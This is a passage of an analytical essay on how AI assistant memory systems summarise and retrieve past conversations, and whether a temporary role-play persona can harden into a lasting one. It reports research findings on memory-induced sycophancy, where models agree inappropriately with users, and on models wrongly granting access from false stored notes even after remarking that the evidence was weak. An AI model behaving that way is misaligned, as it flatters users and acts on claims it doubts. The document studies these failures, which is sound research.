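The checkers had particular trouble when several true statements made a false combination seem plausible. In a controlled test, they accepted 65–88% of invalid memories when the conversation contained such statements, but at most 10% when Liu and Zhao replaced them with irrelevant ones. Dana's evening included plenty of similar material. There was a captain, the captain gave orders, and Dana may well have written "I'd be lost without you."

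Stricter checking can also lead models to reject valid memories. When Liu and Zhao had the checkers confirm four additional details, all of them true, one model's approval rate for valid memories fell from 93.3% to 2.6%, while another's hardly changed.

Kwon found a similar blind spot by asking models whether a memory would mislead a later reader. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught only 6 of the 20 memories that a human had marked as misleading, and the larger Claude Sonnet 5 caught 10. When they missed one, they often explained that the memory had captured the "core fact". A checker using that standard would probably approve "The assistant is Dana's gruff captain", because Dana did ask for one.

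A simple program that compared the source and the memory for certain words caught 19 of the same 20, with some false alarms. But it depends on its word lists. On texts that Kwon had not used to build the lists, it found 94% of negations, 66% of hedges and 49% of phrases that attribute a claim to someone. English has fairly few common ways to say "not", but many more ways to signal doubt or name a source.

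Play is probably like doubt in this respect. People can start a game by saying "let's pretend", "you be the captain" or "stay in character", or by just talking like a sailor. They can end it by saying "game over" or by changing the subject, for example by asking about a tax form.

### From dates and doubts to pretending

These studies measured facts, hedges, dates and conditions, not personas. Their results apply most directly to similar parts of a frame, such as the time limit "just for tonight" or the condition "only during the game". Models that lose the date of an event or the tea in Captain Aurelio's rule probably wouldn't reliably keep these either.

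Liu and Zhao counted cases where a plan became a fact, but not cases where a pretence did, so applying their results to "play" and "let's pretend" is an inference. Pretence might be easier to preserve, because a walrus with a Russian accent is obviously not a fact, and Willison's profile did record it as a request. But a request for bluntness or warmth has no such absurdity to alert the model. In a long game, very few words may mark it as a game, while almost every message supports the role.

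The memories in these studies were also mostly about users and other people rather than the assistant. A system that writes only about the user may store Dana's game as a preference, such as "Dana wants a gruff captain." That omits the limit just as "The assistant is Dana's gruff captain" does, though the two may affect later replies differently.

A fairly simple, direct test could show whether summaries record that a role was temporary. Researchers could write pairs of conversations that are identical except that the user asks for a role "just for tonight" and later ends it in one, but asks for it "from now on" and never ends it in the other. They could run both through several memory systems and give the stored texts to people who had not seen the conversations. If those people could not tell which roles were temporary, the summaries would have lost that information.

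## Whether later sessions act on the summary, and whether errors build up

A summary that has lost its frame can make Dana's captain permanent only if the assistant acts on it in a later session (premise 2) and what the assistant does there shapes the next summary (premise 3). Several studies bear on premise 2, though most measured something other than a persona. There is much less evidence on premise 3.

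### A role that was true once

One test of premise 2 uses a job role instead of a game. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) wrote conversations that mention early on that someone called Alice has become an admin, then move on to other topics. By the time anyone uses the memory, Alice is only a "viewer", the lowest of four access levels. Kwon had mem0 and LangMem, a similar program from LangChain, each turn the conversations into stored facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read those facts and decided whether to grant Alice's requests for access, deny them, or pass them on because it couldn't tell.

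In four of the conversations, somebody mentioned that Alice had lost the admin role. Both programs recorded the change, and the model wrongly granted none of 16 requests. In another four, Alice lost the role outside the conversation. Both programs stored the promotion as a current fact every time, and the model wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0's version and 12 of 16 with LangMem's.

If a system writes its memory after "Game over", Dana's evening is like the first four conversations, because the memory can include the ending. One of mem0's notes from those conversations recorded that the promotion "was rolled back the same day it was granted", which keeps the ending much as version B does. If the system writes its memory during the banter and never updates it, Dana's evening is like the other four conversations. One of mem0's notes from those included a rough date for the promotion,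 so a careful reader could have asked whether it was still current, but the model granted most of the requests anyway.

The stored note was the model's only information about Alice's access. In a separate test, Kwon gave three models a false note together with a staff directory that listed the correct level, and none of them granted access wrongly. Dana's assistant would also have more than the note to go on, so a note about tone may have less influence than a note about access. But a spreadsheet question doesn't contradict the captain the way the directory contradicted the note about Alice.

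### Wording and source

Kwon put the false claim that Alice is an admin directly into the prompt, in several wordings, to find out what the models were responding to. The table shows the share of requests each model wrongly granted.

| Wording | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
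| "A user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Attributed to the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model that treated Alice as an admin throughout would score 81%, because of the mix of requests. Tentative wording made a large difference, but naming a source made almost none except with Claude Haiku 4.5. When Alice really was an admin and a confident note gave her level as "viewer", all three models that Kwon tested denied every request, so they weren't simply inclined to say yes.

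Some hedges had no effect on most of the models. With four of the five, "Alice is reportedly an admin" led to as many wrong grants as the plain statement. Kwon also read the reasons three of the models gave. In 18 of 19 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had pointed out that the evidence was weak but granted the request anyway. A qualification can therefore survive in memory, and a model can notice it, without changing what the model does.

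If this also holds for personas, "According to Dana, the assistant is a gruff captain" would work about as badly as version C. Version B should do better because it makes a different claim, that Dana asked for a role-play and that it ended. But Kwon didn't test time limits or pretence, so we don't know whether models would treat "for one evening" more like "probably" or more like "reportedly".

Kwon also compared ways of storing a casual remark that Alice had been promoted. In every trial, mem0 and LangMem turned the remark into an unattributed claim about Alice's access, while a store that kept messages verbatim never did. The verbatim store's result was almost guaranteed, because Kwon counted a memory as rewritten if it had no word showing where the claim came from, and that store labeled every message "user:".

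Keeping the original words also helped less than one might expect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no wrong grants when it read them, but the other four models made as many as with the rewritten versions. This may be partly because the remark, "her clearance is admin now", was casual but not very tentative.

### What memories do to agreement

A persona also includes a stance towards the user. Researchers have closely measured one part of this stance, sycophancy, by testing whether stored memories make an assistant agree with the user when it shouldn't. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models questions along with 4 to 16 short memories about the user. They tested for both sycophancy and "cross-domain leakage", in which a memory from one part of the user's life affects an unrelated answer. An example would be a captain turning up in a tax question.

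The median model failed on about 98% of the sycophancy items and 53% of the leakage items. These figures are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers used a search algorithm to find combinations that made models fail, and they counted an item as failed if any one of three answers did. GPT-5.2 failed on 59% of the sycophancy items but only 4% of the leakage items, so a model can learn to ignore irrelevant memories.

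When Pulipaka and colleagues swapped the memories between items, leakage fell by a factor of 2 to 12, so the particular memories must have caused much of it. They also put some of the questions at the end of longer conversations about something else, and the models failed about as often as before, which suggests that a new subject doesn't necessarily stop a model from using an old memory.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, better show the usual size of the effect, because they didn't select their questions by whether models failed on them. They sent 14 models 3,298 messages in which a user makes a doubtful claim or asks for approval, with and without a one-paragraph profile of that user. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o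 mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. When about 32,000 tokens of technical conversation came between the profile and the message, the average increase fell to 3.9 points. A long conversation therefore seems to weaken the effect of a stored description, even if a few turns on another subject don't.

Unlike those two studies, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared a summary with the conversations behind it. In the study, 38 students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of about 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. They presented the dilemmas alone, with a student's whole conversation history, or with a memory profile that a model had written from that history. A reply counted as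 sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The table shows the estimated change in the rate of sycophantic replies, in percentage points, compared with no history.

| Model | Whole conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | No significant change | No significant change |

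Three of the models became far more agreeable when given a profile summarising the conversations than when given the conversations. But the profile came with a prompt to personalise the reply, which the conversations did not, and Jain and colleagues suspect that the prompt mattered more than the information about the user. The results for Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5.1 also count against the idea that summaries generally influence models more than transcripts do.

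All these memories were about users. The results show that a short stored text can change how an assistant treats someone, and by how much in some models. They don't show that an assistant would take on a role described in such a text.

A model can also lose track of how a user relates to a subject even when the summary it reads is accurate. *What Claude Saw Below*, an essay by a researcher who works on AI-related delusions, describes a glitch from July 2026 in which Claude Opus 5 continued an unfinished message with whatever seemed to fit. Claude had summaries of the researcher's work in its memory, and many of the continuations were about delusions. But in them, the researcher writes, "Rather than studying delusions, I was now experiencing them." The glitch took Claude out of its usual way of answering, so it is a poor guide to ordinary use. Still, the continuations kept the subject of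 the memories and changed the researcher's relation to it, as happens when "Dana played a game with a captain" becomes "Dana has a captain".

### Changing a self-description and changing it back

A line in a persona block should affect an assistant's manner more directly than a note about the user. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested this with an agent whose self-description called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that called for short, decisive answers with few caveats, let the agent build up memories under the new description, and then restored the old one without deleting the memories. In each condition, the agent answered five questions about risky work decisions, such as whether to approve a vendor's contract. Another model scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive manner and how well they matched the current self-description.

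| Self-description | Memories from the decisive period | Decisive manner | Match with self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | No | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive | No | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive | Yes | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Careful (restored) | Yes | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The first two rows support premise 2 for systems with a persona block. Changing a short self-description was enough to change the agent's manner, even without supporting memories. In the last row, which covers undoing such a change, Tallam calculates the share of the change that remained as (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68, or about two thirds. By analogy, Dana could have "I am Dana's gruff captain" deleted from the persona block and still meet a fairly gruff assistant if other notes from the captain's time remained in memory.

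The analogy is loose, however, because the user in the experiment repeatedly asked for speed and confidence while the agent was building up its memories. An agent that stayed decisive afterwards may just have been following those requests. Dana, by contrast, asked for the captain once and then ended the game. The experiment was also small, with one model answering five questions.

Tallam ran a second experiment with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, measuring how far their answers differed in meaning from the original careful agent's. After Tallam restored the careful description, about 80% of that distance remained. This result is weaker than the first, though it looks stronger, because the "memories" were a fixed set of 50 technical questions with short answers, which neither model had written. Once the careful description was back, nothing in the context came from the decisive period,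 so the remaining distance could only show that 50 short answers affect what a model writes next. GPT-4o mini's replies averaged 1,580 characters with the careful description alone and 575 with the same description plus the 50 items. Tallam acknowledges that any change to the context might have produced the result.

### A persona on record that the agent didn't use

An agent can also have a persona in its context and not act on it. In February 2026, an agent called Paul, which ran on a customised version of OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.5, answered its user's greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced the fault to the software, which had put the text describing Paul into the system prompt only on the first turn of the session, although the whole conversation was still in the context.

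Fraile Navarro recreated the fault on purpose. Before the user's greeting, each agent received between 1 and 15 "heartbeats", automatic messages that prompt an agent to check for anything to do. When Paul's description was missing from the system prompt, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong. The agent treated Paul as someone else, failed to recognise that its user was writing to it, or replied with a code meant for the heartbeats. When the description was there on every turn, none of 20 sessions did. A single heartbeat was enough to cause the failure, and 15 didn't make it more likely.

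Some of the agents seemed to recover when the user contradicted them. But when Fraile Navarro asked these agents "who am I talking to right now?", only 1 of 18 answered as Paul. The rest answered as Claude and treated "Paul" as a name or a role, if they mentioned it at all. All 17 agents that had kept the description answered as Paul.

This is evidence against premise 2. Paul's agents had a much fuller record of their persona than one line in a summary, yet most of them dropped it after a single automatic message. If a transcript of Dana's evening reappeared on Thursday among other old messages, the assistant might well treat the captain as something from the past.

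The position of the text seems to have been decisive, though. When Fraile Navarro put Paul's description back in the system prompt, Paul returned in all ten sessions. Many memory systems also put their notes in the system prompt, which Pulipaka and colleagues describe as the common design in current assistants. A captain described in such a note would have the same advantage as Paul's restored description.

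The persona also survived in all 20 sessions where the agent had a conversation full of references to Paul with a person instead of a heartbeat. A user who plays along can evidently keep a persona going without help from the system prompt. These experiments used only one model, and the last question measured only what the agent called itself, so an assistant that answered "I'm Claude" could still have had a gruff tone.

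### Compaction in long coding sessions

Ding and colleagues tested more directly whether writing a summary affects a persona. They collected 57 long sessions, most of them coding work, and compared the model's manner just before and just after 169 compactions. On a scale from 0 to 3, the gap between the model's wording and that of a typical assistant shrank by 0.03 on average. They had decided in advance that a change of up to 0.08 in either direction wouldn't be meaningful. By that standard, compaction neither restored the usual persona nor moved the model further from it.

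If summaries generally exaggerated the manner a model had fallen into, 169 of them should have been enough to show it. But nobody in these sessions had asked the model to play a role, so no summary could have left out that a role was meant to be temporary. Ding and colleagues also found that text from unrelated sessions shifted a model's manner about as much as text from its own sessions. This suggests that the shift came from having real work of this kind in the context. A summary of the same work would presumably sustain the shift even if it didn't describe anyone's character.

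Compaction also happens mid-session, when the job continues and the next message is usually on the same topic, but Dana's assistant would read its summary days later, before a question on a different topic.

The scores are also uncertain. With the main judging model, the gap averaged only 0.165 points across the 57 sessions, and when Ding and colleagues had five models judge the same material, they disagreed about whether there was a gap and in which direction. A summary can't do much to amplify a change that small. In the session they studied most closely, the gap grew after a compaction about as often as it shrank. These results make a strong, regular effect of compaction unlikely, but an average can hide individual cases, and an occasional summary could still turn a role played for one evening into a lasting one.

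### How a session can seem to confirm its own note

Suppose version C leads the assistant to greet Dana on Thursday with "What now, sailor?" and Dana, slightly surprised, types "Aye, a spreadsheet." The next summary can then draw on both the old note and a transcript of the assistant talking like a captain. The assistant talked that way only because of the note, so its lines in the transcript are not independent evidence.

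Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that Dana really wants a permanent captain. Without any note, Thursday's assistant would be gruff 60% of the time if Dana wanted the captain, because Dana would ask for it, and 5% of the time if not. Gruffness on Thursday would then be 12 times as likely if Dana wanted the captain, so seeing it would raise the probability that Dana does from 10% to about 57% (odds of 1:9 to 12:9). A second gruff session would raise it to about 94% (144:9).

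With the note in its context, however, the assistant might be gruff 90% of the time whether Dana wanted it or not. A gruff session on Thursday is equally likely either way, so the chance should stay at 1 in 10 however many such sessions there are. A language model doesn't calculate like this when it writes a summary. But if it treats each transcript as new evidence, it will make the same mistake, which it can't avoid unless it knows that the note was in the assistant's context on Thursday.

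Dana's unprompted behavior is better evidence. If Dana opens the session with "Ahoy, Captain" before the assistant has written anything, that suggests a lasting wish for the game. Replying "Aye" to a gruff greeting is much weaker evidence, because people tend to play along. If Dana ignores the greeting and pastes in the spreadsheet, that is hardly evidence.

Dana can also break the loop by complaining. Kwon's first four conversations suggest that this would often work, since both programs updated the role when corrected in the same conversation. Even a short reminder can be enough within a session. Ding and colleagues restored the usual wording in nearly every model they tested by inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens that included the statement "You are an AI assistant".

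Dana would probably object to being called a sailor in the middle of a tax return. Users would have much less reason to complain about an assistant that had become a little too ready to agree, as in the studies of memory profiles, so the loop might preserve a flattering manner for longer than a ridiculous one.

None of these studies ran the full loop, in which a note shapes a session and a summary of that session replaces the note. Tallam's first experiment comes closest, because the agent chose what to store while it was acting on the edited description. But the user's requests for speed were the same throughout, so we can't tell how much the agent learned from the user and how much it learned from its own behaviour.

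### How errors could add up

Errors could build up even without this loop, simply because a system keeps rewriting its summary. A simple model shows how, again with invented numbers. Let *q* be the chance that a rewrite drops the frame from a note that still has it. The frame then survives *n* rewrites with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* = 0.1 and no corrections, the chance that it has gone after ten rewrites is

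1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or about 65%, although each rewrite was 90% reliable.

Now let *r* be the chance that a rewrite restores a missing frame, because the system goes back to the original messages or because Dana has complained. If *u* is the share of notes without a frame, each round of rewriting adds (1 − *u*)*q* to that share and removes *ur*. In the long run the two are equal, so

*u* = *q* / (*q* + *r*)

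The table gives the share of notes that have lost their frame when *q* is 0.1 and every note starts with one.

| Chance of correction (*r*) | After 5 rewrites | After 10 rewrites | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 65% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 39% | 60% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 45% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 25% | 25% |

Over five rewrites, corrections have only a modest effect unless they are common. Over a year of nightly rewrites, they largely determine the outcome, which then depends on how *r* compares with *q* and hardly at all on how good the first summary was. Premise 3 also matters here, because if a session in character makes the note look better supported, the next rewrite is less likely to correct it, which lowers *r*.

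The model doesn't cover summaries that omit the captain altogether, which leave nothing to correct. It also assumes that every rewrite carries the same risk, an assumption that experiments with repeated rewriting can test.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, for five rounds in all. Another model judged whether each version sounded more certain than the original. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of sentences from radiology reports more certain after one round and 40% after five. If each round had an independent 20% chance of making a sentence more certain, and later rounds never reversed the change, the figure after five would have been 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. So errors did build up, but more slowly than this calculation predicts. Perhaps some sentences reliably keep their hedges, or later rounds restored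 some of the doubt.

Sentences from scientific papers changed mostly in the first round and little after that. Where this pattern holds, the first summary deserves the most attention, and later rewrites do less harm than a simple calculation would predict.

The direction of the errors also matters, because mistakes that add doubt can partly cancel out mistakes that remove it. In single rewrites, most of the models in the study were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a sentence more certain as less certain, though Llama 3.3 70B more often made the medical sentences less certain. When medical sentences were paraphrased repeatedly, the share that became more certain kept growing, while the share that became less certain stayed about the same.

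Liu and Zhao found a much steeper rise in errors when models rewrote stored memories, though the two studies aren't directly comparable. Rewriting a memory is also harder than paraphrasing a sentence, because the model has to combine the old text with new material and decide what to leave out. An assistant's summary is more like a stored memory in this respect.

How much is lost also depends on what the model does to the text in each round. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had models repeatedly translate English news into other languages and back, and found that the amount of distortion depended on which languages were used. A value of *q* measured on one task may therefore not hold for another.

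Repeated rewriting may also pull texts in a particular direction. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of models and tracked how positive, toxic, difficult and long they became. They found that biases too small to matter in one output can add up, and that some chains move towards "attractors", states that texts tend to approach as they are rewritten. Nobody has looked for attractors in summaries about an assistant. The captain could become more firmly established with each version if models tend to write about stable relationships, or could gradually disappear, along with any record that Dana asked for one, if they tend to write about the user's job and diet.

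## What retrieving the original words preserves, and where it fails

A system that keeps the original messages has a record of Dana's evening that can't change over time. "Just for tonight" and "Game over, thanks" stay exactly as Dana typed them. But an assistant usually reads only a few excerpts chosen by a search program, and these may all come from the middle of the game.

### How the search works

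Verbatim retrieval usually takes four steps:

1. The program splits past conversations into units. A unit can be one message, a few neighbouring messages or a whole session.
2. A model turns each unit into an embedding (a list of numbers), as in Smallville.
3. When the user writes something new, the program embeds that too and ranks the stored units by how well they match it.
4. The program puts the best matches into the context window, and the assistant replies with them in view.

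Many programs also compare keywords in step 3. *MemRouter* (2026) describes a system that combines the two kinds of match:

score = 0.7 × similarity of meaning + 0.3 × keyword match

Searching by meaning can connect "dental checkup" with "dentist appointment", while keyword search catches exact names and dates. The system then adjusts the scores and retrieves the 60 highest-scoring messages.

When an assistant retrieves the original words, no model has to rephrase them, though one may still decide which to keep. In MemRouter, a component called a router chooses which messages to store. It could leave out "Game over, thanks" as too trivial and so lose the record that Dana's game had ended.

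### What the original words make possible

The original messages record what Dana asked for, for how long, and who said what and when. MemRouter stores each message with its time and speaker and makes both searchable. "I'd be lost without you" is a joke if the captain said it but may be an admission if Dana did, so knowing the speaker can change how a line should be read.

Keeping the original messages also makes it easier to record a change. *MemFit* (2026) describes a store that never merges, rewrites or deletes anything. If a user corrects an earlier statement, the store keeps both statements with their dates. It would keep both Dana's request and "Game over", and the program wouldn't need to detect that one cancels the other. The model would still need both messages in its context to infer that the game had ended.

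Retrieving the original words also lets a model correct a wrong conclusion. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, tested this with problems such as the total price of 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2. A false note gave the pens' subtotal as $27, which led the model to a total of $55 instead of $46. Kwon then opened a new session with only a short memory of the first and told the model that the pens' subtotal was wrong. If the memory held only the wrong total, neither Llama 3.1 8B nor Grok 4.3 ever found the right answer. If it held the prices and quantities instead, within the same length limit, they found it 99% and 100% of the time.

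The wrong total could also be worse than no memory. Llama and Grok both declined to answer when the memory was empty, but when it contained the wrong total, Llama gave a wrong answer 17% of the time and Grok 57%. Of the eight models Kwon tested, four declined in both cases, all of them from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Version C could do similar harm, since an assistant with no memory of Tuesday would use its normal manner. But a persona should be easier to correct than a sum, because Dana can supply the missing fact by saying "That was only for Tuesday." When Kwon's correction included the right total, Llama and Claude Sonnet always gave it, even with the bad memory. Claude Opus gave it 22% of the time and otherwise declined to answer.

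Keeping the source doesn't help if the search doesn't find it. Kwon also stored the turns of the first session as separate units and gave the model the four that best matched the correction. The model recovered the right answer only 6% of the time. Searching directly for the original items and quantities did about as badly, at 9%, while a short note written to keep the source reached 97%. The prices were listed once in the conversation, but the wrong total was repeated many times after that, so neither search reliably found the prices.

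Dana's evening has the same shape. "Just for tonight" appears once, and banter fills most of what follows.

### Dana asks about the kitchen

Suppose the game lasted ten messages and the program stored each one separately. Message 1 is Dana's request, message 4 is the captain's "Aye, swab the kitchen first", and message 9 is "Game over, thanks." On Thursday Dana asks, "Should I clean the kitchen or the bathroom first?" The match values below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the last column applies MemRouter's weights.

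| Stored message | Meaning | Keywords | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Aye, swab the kitchen first" | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| "Just for tonight, play a gruff ship's captain…" | 0.40 | 0 | 0.28 |
| "Game over, thanks." | 0.10 | 0 | 0.07 |

The captain's line ranks highest because it shares "kitchen" and "first" with the question. If Dana had asked "Which chores should I do first?", the word "chores" would have helped the program find the request. "Game over, thanks" has almost nothing in common with any question about housework, so it would probably rank low however Dana phrased the question.

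Both parts of the frame are still in storage. Whether they reach the model depends on how much text comes back along with the captain's line:

| Unit | Messages the model receives | "Just for tonight" | "Game over" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 4 | Missing | Missing |
| The match, one message before it and two after | 3 to 6 | Missing | Missing |
| The whole session | 1 to 10 | Included | Included |

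The middle row follows a rule from *MemMachine* (2026), which points out that messages in a conversation depend on each other. For example, answering a question about "the restaurant recommendation" also requires the nearby messages in which the user gave the constraints. Retrieving nearby messages works when people state their constraints just before they get an answer, but the limits of a game are often set at its start and end. From message 4, the program would have to go back three messages and forward five to include both, and in a game of forty messages no small window would be enough.

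The program could also return more units, such as 60 messages. These would probably include all of Dana's game if the history were short. After a year of conversations about housework, the search might miss the request because 60 other messages match better.

Even without its frame, the excerpt is more accurate than version C because it shows only that the assistant wrote certain words on Tuesday, not that the assistant is a captain. A capable model might well infer from "swab" that this was a game, but a merely blunt answer from Tuesday would contain no such clue.

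A unit can also cover one topic instead of having a fixed length. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Memory Construction and Retrieval for Personalized Conversational Agents*, had GPT-4 divide each session into consecutive single-topic segments. A segment about Dana's game would probably start with her request, so a search that found the captain's line would also bring back "just for tonight". The segment might not include the end of the game, because each exchange belongs to exactly one segment and "Game over, thanks" could be placed in the next one, with a question about a tax form.

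Segments also did best in the researchers' tests on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long, machine-generated conversations. GPT-4 rated the answers from 0 to 100, and each method supplied roughly the same amount of text:

| Unit | Keyword search | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|
| One exchange | 65.6 | 58.0 |
| Topical segment | 71.6 | 69.3 |
| Whole session | 63.2 | 51.2 |

GPT-3.5 wrote these answers, so the gaps may differ in size for current models. Pan and colleagues explain that retrieving single exchanges gives the model fragments, while retrieving whole sessions brings in irrelevant material.

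Other researchers favour smaller units. *TiMem* (2026) reports that accuracy on LoCoMo fell as each basic memory covered more of the conversation, from one turn up to eight, though a model wrote those memories. *Back to Basics* (2026) recommends retrieving the single most relevant turn so that other text doesn't dilute it. That is sensible for finding a fact, but the single turn in the first row of Dana's table includes neither part of the frame.

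*ContextFact* (2026) groups related messages even when they are far apart. In one of its examples, Nate talks about tournament stress and the comfort of having turtles, the conversation moves to Joanna's stuffed dog, and then Nate returns to the turtles. The system combines turns 3, 9 and 11 into one memory. It could presumably link Dana's request with the message "Game over" in the same way, if it identified the two as related.

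### Old lines as examples to imitate

Retrieving more of the session makes the frame more likely to reach the model, but it also retrieves more text in the captain's voice. Language models tend to continue in the style of the text in their context, so an excerpt can serve as an example of how to talk to Dana. Version B only reports the role-play, so it contains nothing in the captain's voice to copy.

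Models reuse their earlier replies within a conversation. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had a judging model check 729 replies by GPT-5.2 in 150 real conversations. It flagged 14.3% of the replies for wrongly carrying something over from an earlier one. The most common problem, found in 39 cases, was keeping to the content or style of an earlier reply when the user had asked for something different. Only six cases were classed as repeated reasoning patterns or stylistic habits.

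Huang and colleagues tested whether the old replies were responsible by replacing them with unrelated text of the same length and regenerating the faulty replies. None of the 96 cases in the three most common categories recurred. Chance alone is unlikely to explain all 96, though some might have gone away on a second attempt anyway.

Across four models, replacing each old reply with a one-sentence summary also often produced better new replies than keeping the full history. Median reply length fell by about 25% because the models repeated themselves less. This gives some support for preferring a dull summary, though the researchers measured the quality of answers, not the assistant's persona.

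*Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) looks more directly at style. It reports that when one model takes over a conversation that another model started, the new model picks up some of the old one's style. Having a third model paraphrase the old replies removed much of the effect, which suggests that the exact wording carries much of the style. But the new model did more than repeat phrases. Only 1.3% of DeepSeek's 8-grams, which are short runs of text, also appeared in the history, and masking them didn't change the shift in style. The shift was still detectable on an unrelated task. By analogy, a captain's line in the context could make an answer about a spreadsheet gruffer without adding any nautical words.

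Both studies presented the old replies as the assistant's own turns in the conversation. GPT-5.2 once apologised for "my earlier replies", which were actually the researchers' filler text. A memory system might instead present an old reply as a dated note, and a model may be less likely to continue in the voice of a note.

A change of subject may also weaken the effect. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that behaviour such as refusing a request tends to carry over from one turn to the next, but stopped doing so when the conversation was incoherent. An old line in the captain's voice followed by a tax question isn't very coherent. The kitchen question is riskier, because it resembles what Dana asked on Tuesday. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that the more a new task resembled a retrieved record, the more closely an agent's output followed it. This evidence comes from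 agents doing tasks such as driving, so it applies to a captain's voice only by analogy.

Tallam's second experiment is closer in form because it used stored text, 50 short answers that made GPT-4o mini's replies shorter. But no one seems to have tested whether an excerpt from a finished role-play makes an assistant resume the role in a new session.

Storing only the user's messages, as Zhou and colleagues did in one version of their raw-history search, can reduce the risk. Like ChatGPT's 2025 record of recent conversations, this would keep the frame and drop the captain's lines. But Dana's "Aye, Captain" would remain, and the assistant couldn't look up what it had recommended. In LongMemEval-S, 56 of the 500 questions are about things the assistant said.

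### Original text against facts and summaries

Most comparisons between original and derived text are based on a model's answers to factual questions about old conversations. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) combined three ways of storing conversations with three ways of searching them. They stored each conversation as original text in chunks of three turns, as facts extracted in the style of mem0, or as one summary per session in the style of MemGPT. They searched by embeddings, by keywords, or by both, with GPT-5.2 choosing the best results. GPT-5-mini then answered 1,540 LoCoMo questions using the top five results.

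| Stored text | Embeddings | Keywords | Both, with GPT-5.2 choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chunks | 77.9% | 59.2% | 81.1% |
| Extracted facts | 72.2% | 49.4% | 77.3% |
| Session summaries | 70.1% | 62.7% | 73.3% |

Original text did best except with keyword search, where summaries were 3.5 points ahead. Yuan and colleagues suggest this is because summaries pack more of the useful words into less text. The search method mattered more than how the text was stored, with averages ranging from 57.1% to 77.2%. Even with the best combination, fewer than a third of the retrieved chunks were relevant to the question.

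Under the fact-extraction prompt, the model had to write statements that make sense without the original conversation and sort them into types such as event, preference and relationship. Dana's game could go under any of these three, but a model that filed it as a relationship might well write something like version C. The summary prompt included an instruction to keep references to time, which should have encouraged the model to keep "just for tonight".

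*Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) changed only what the system stored. With GPT-4o answering, original chunks scored 43.9% on three of LoCoMo's categories, compared with 28.0% for extracted items. On LongMemEval-S, the scores were 67.4% and 45.4%. The LoCoMo scores are lower than Yuan and colleagues' partly because the paper left out the easiest category.

Several checks suggest that lost detail caused most of the gap. Giving the model more extracted items, so that it had about as much text as with the original chunks, raised the LoCoMo score only to 29.2%. Deleting random words from the original chunks steadily lowered their score, to 9.0% when only a fifth of the text was left. When An stored extracted items alongside the originals, the score was 42.5%, not significantly different from using the originals alone, so the harm came from replacing the originals.

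An's test of instructions comes closest to testing a frame. In An's example, a user writes "Please use type hints everywhere" early in a long programming conversation, and a summary turns this into "the user prefers type hints". On questions about planted details of this kind, a system using summaries gave the exact answer 14% of the time, compared with 91% for one that retrieved the original wording. Scoring by exact wording favours the original text, but losing "everywhere" also changes the instruction, because the word, like "just for tonight", determines how far a request extends.

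Derived text does better than the original words when the model can read only a little text. LightMem is a memory system that condenses the user's messages into short entries. *Reproducing LightMem* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared these entries with the original messages, using 11 search methods and 444 questions from LongMemEval-S. When the model could read only about 330 tokens per question, the entries scored an average of 5.5 points higher. At about 935 tokens, they had no average advantage.

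Zhou and colleagues also removed most of the effect of search by giving the model either the messages that contained the answer or the entries LightMem had made from those messages. The model answered 89.0% of questions correctly from the messages and 77.7% from the entries. Some entries included unrelated material, which may explain part of the difference, but condensing the messages probably lost or changed some answers.

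Extracted items clearly did better than original chunks on some tests. On LoCoMo questions that had no answer, An's system correctly declined 15.0% of the time with extracted items and only 6.5% with original chunks, because the chunks more often contained a misleading detail that the model then repeated. The same problem could arise in Dana's case, where an excerpt can match the question without being a good guide to the answer. On an artificial test that combined several planted facts in each question, the same system scored 81.0% with extracted items and about 25% with original chunks.

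The evidence on real multi-session questions conflicts. According to *KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026), the original LongMemEval study found that storing facts helped with questions about several sessions. On LongMemEval-S, An found the reverse, with original chunks scoring 62.8% and extracted items 34.7%.

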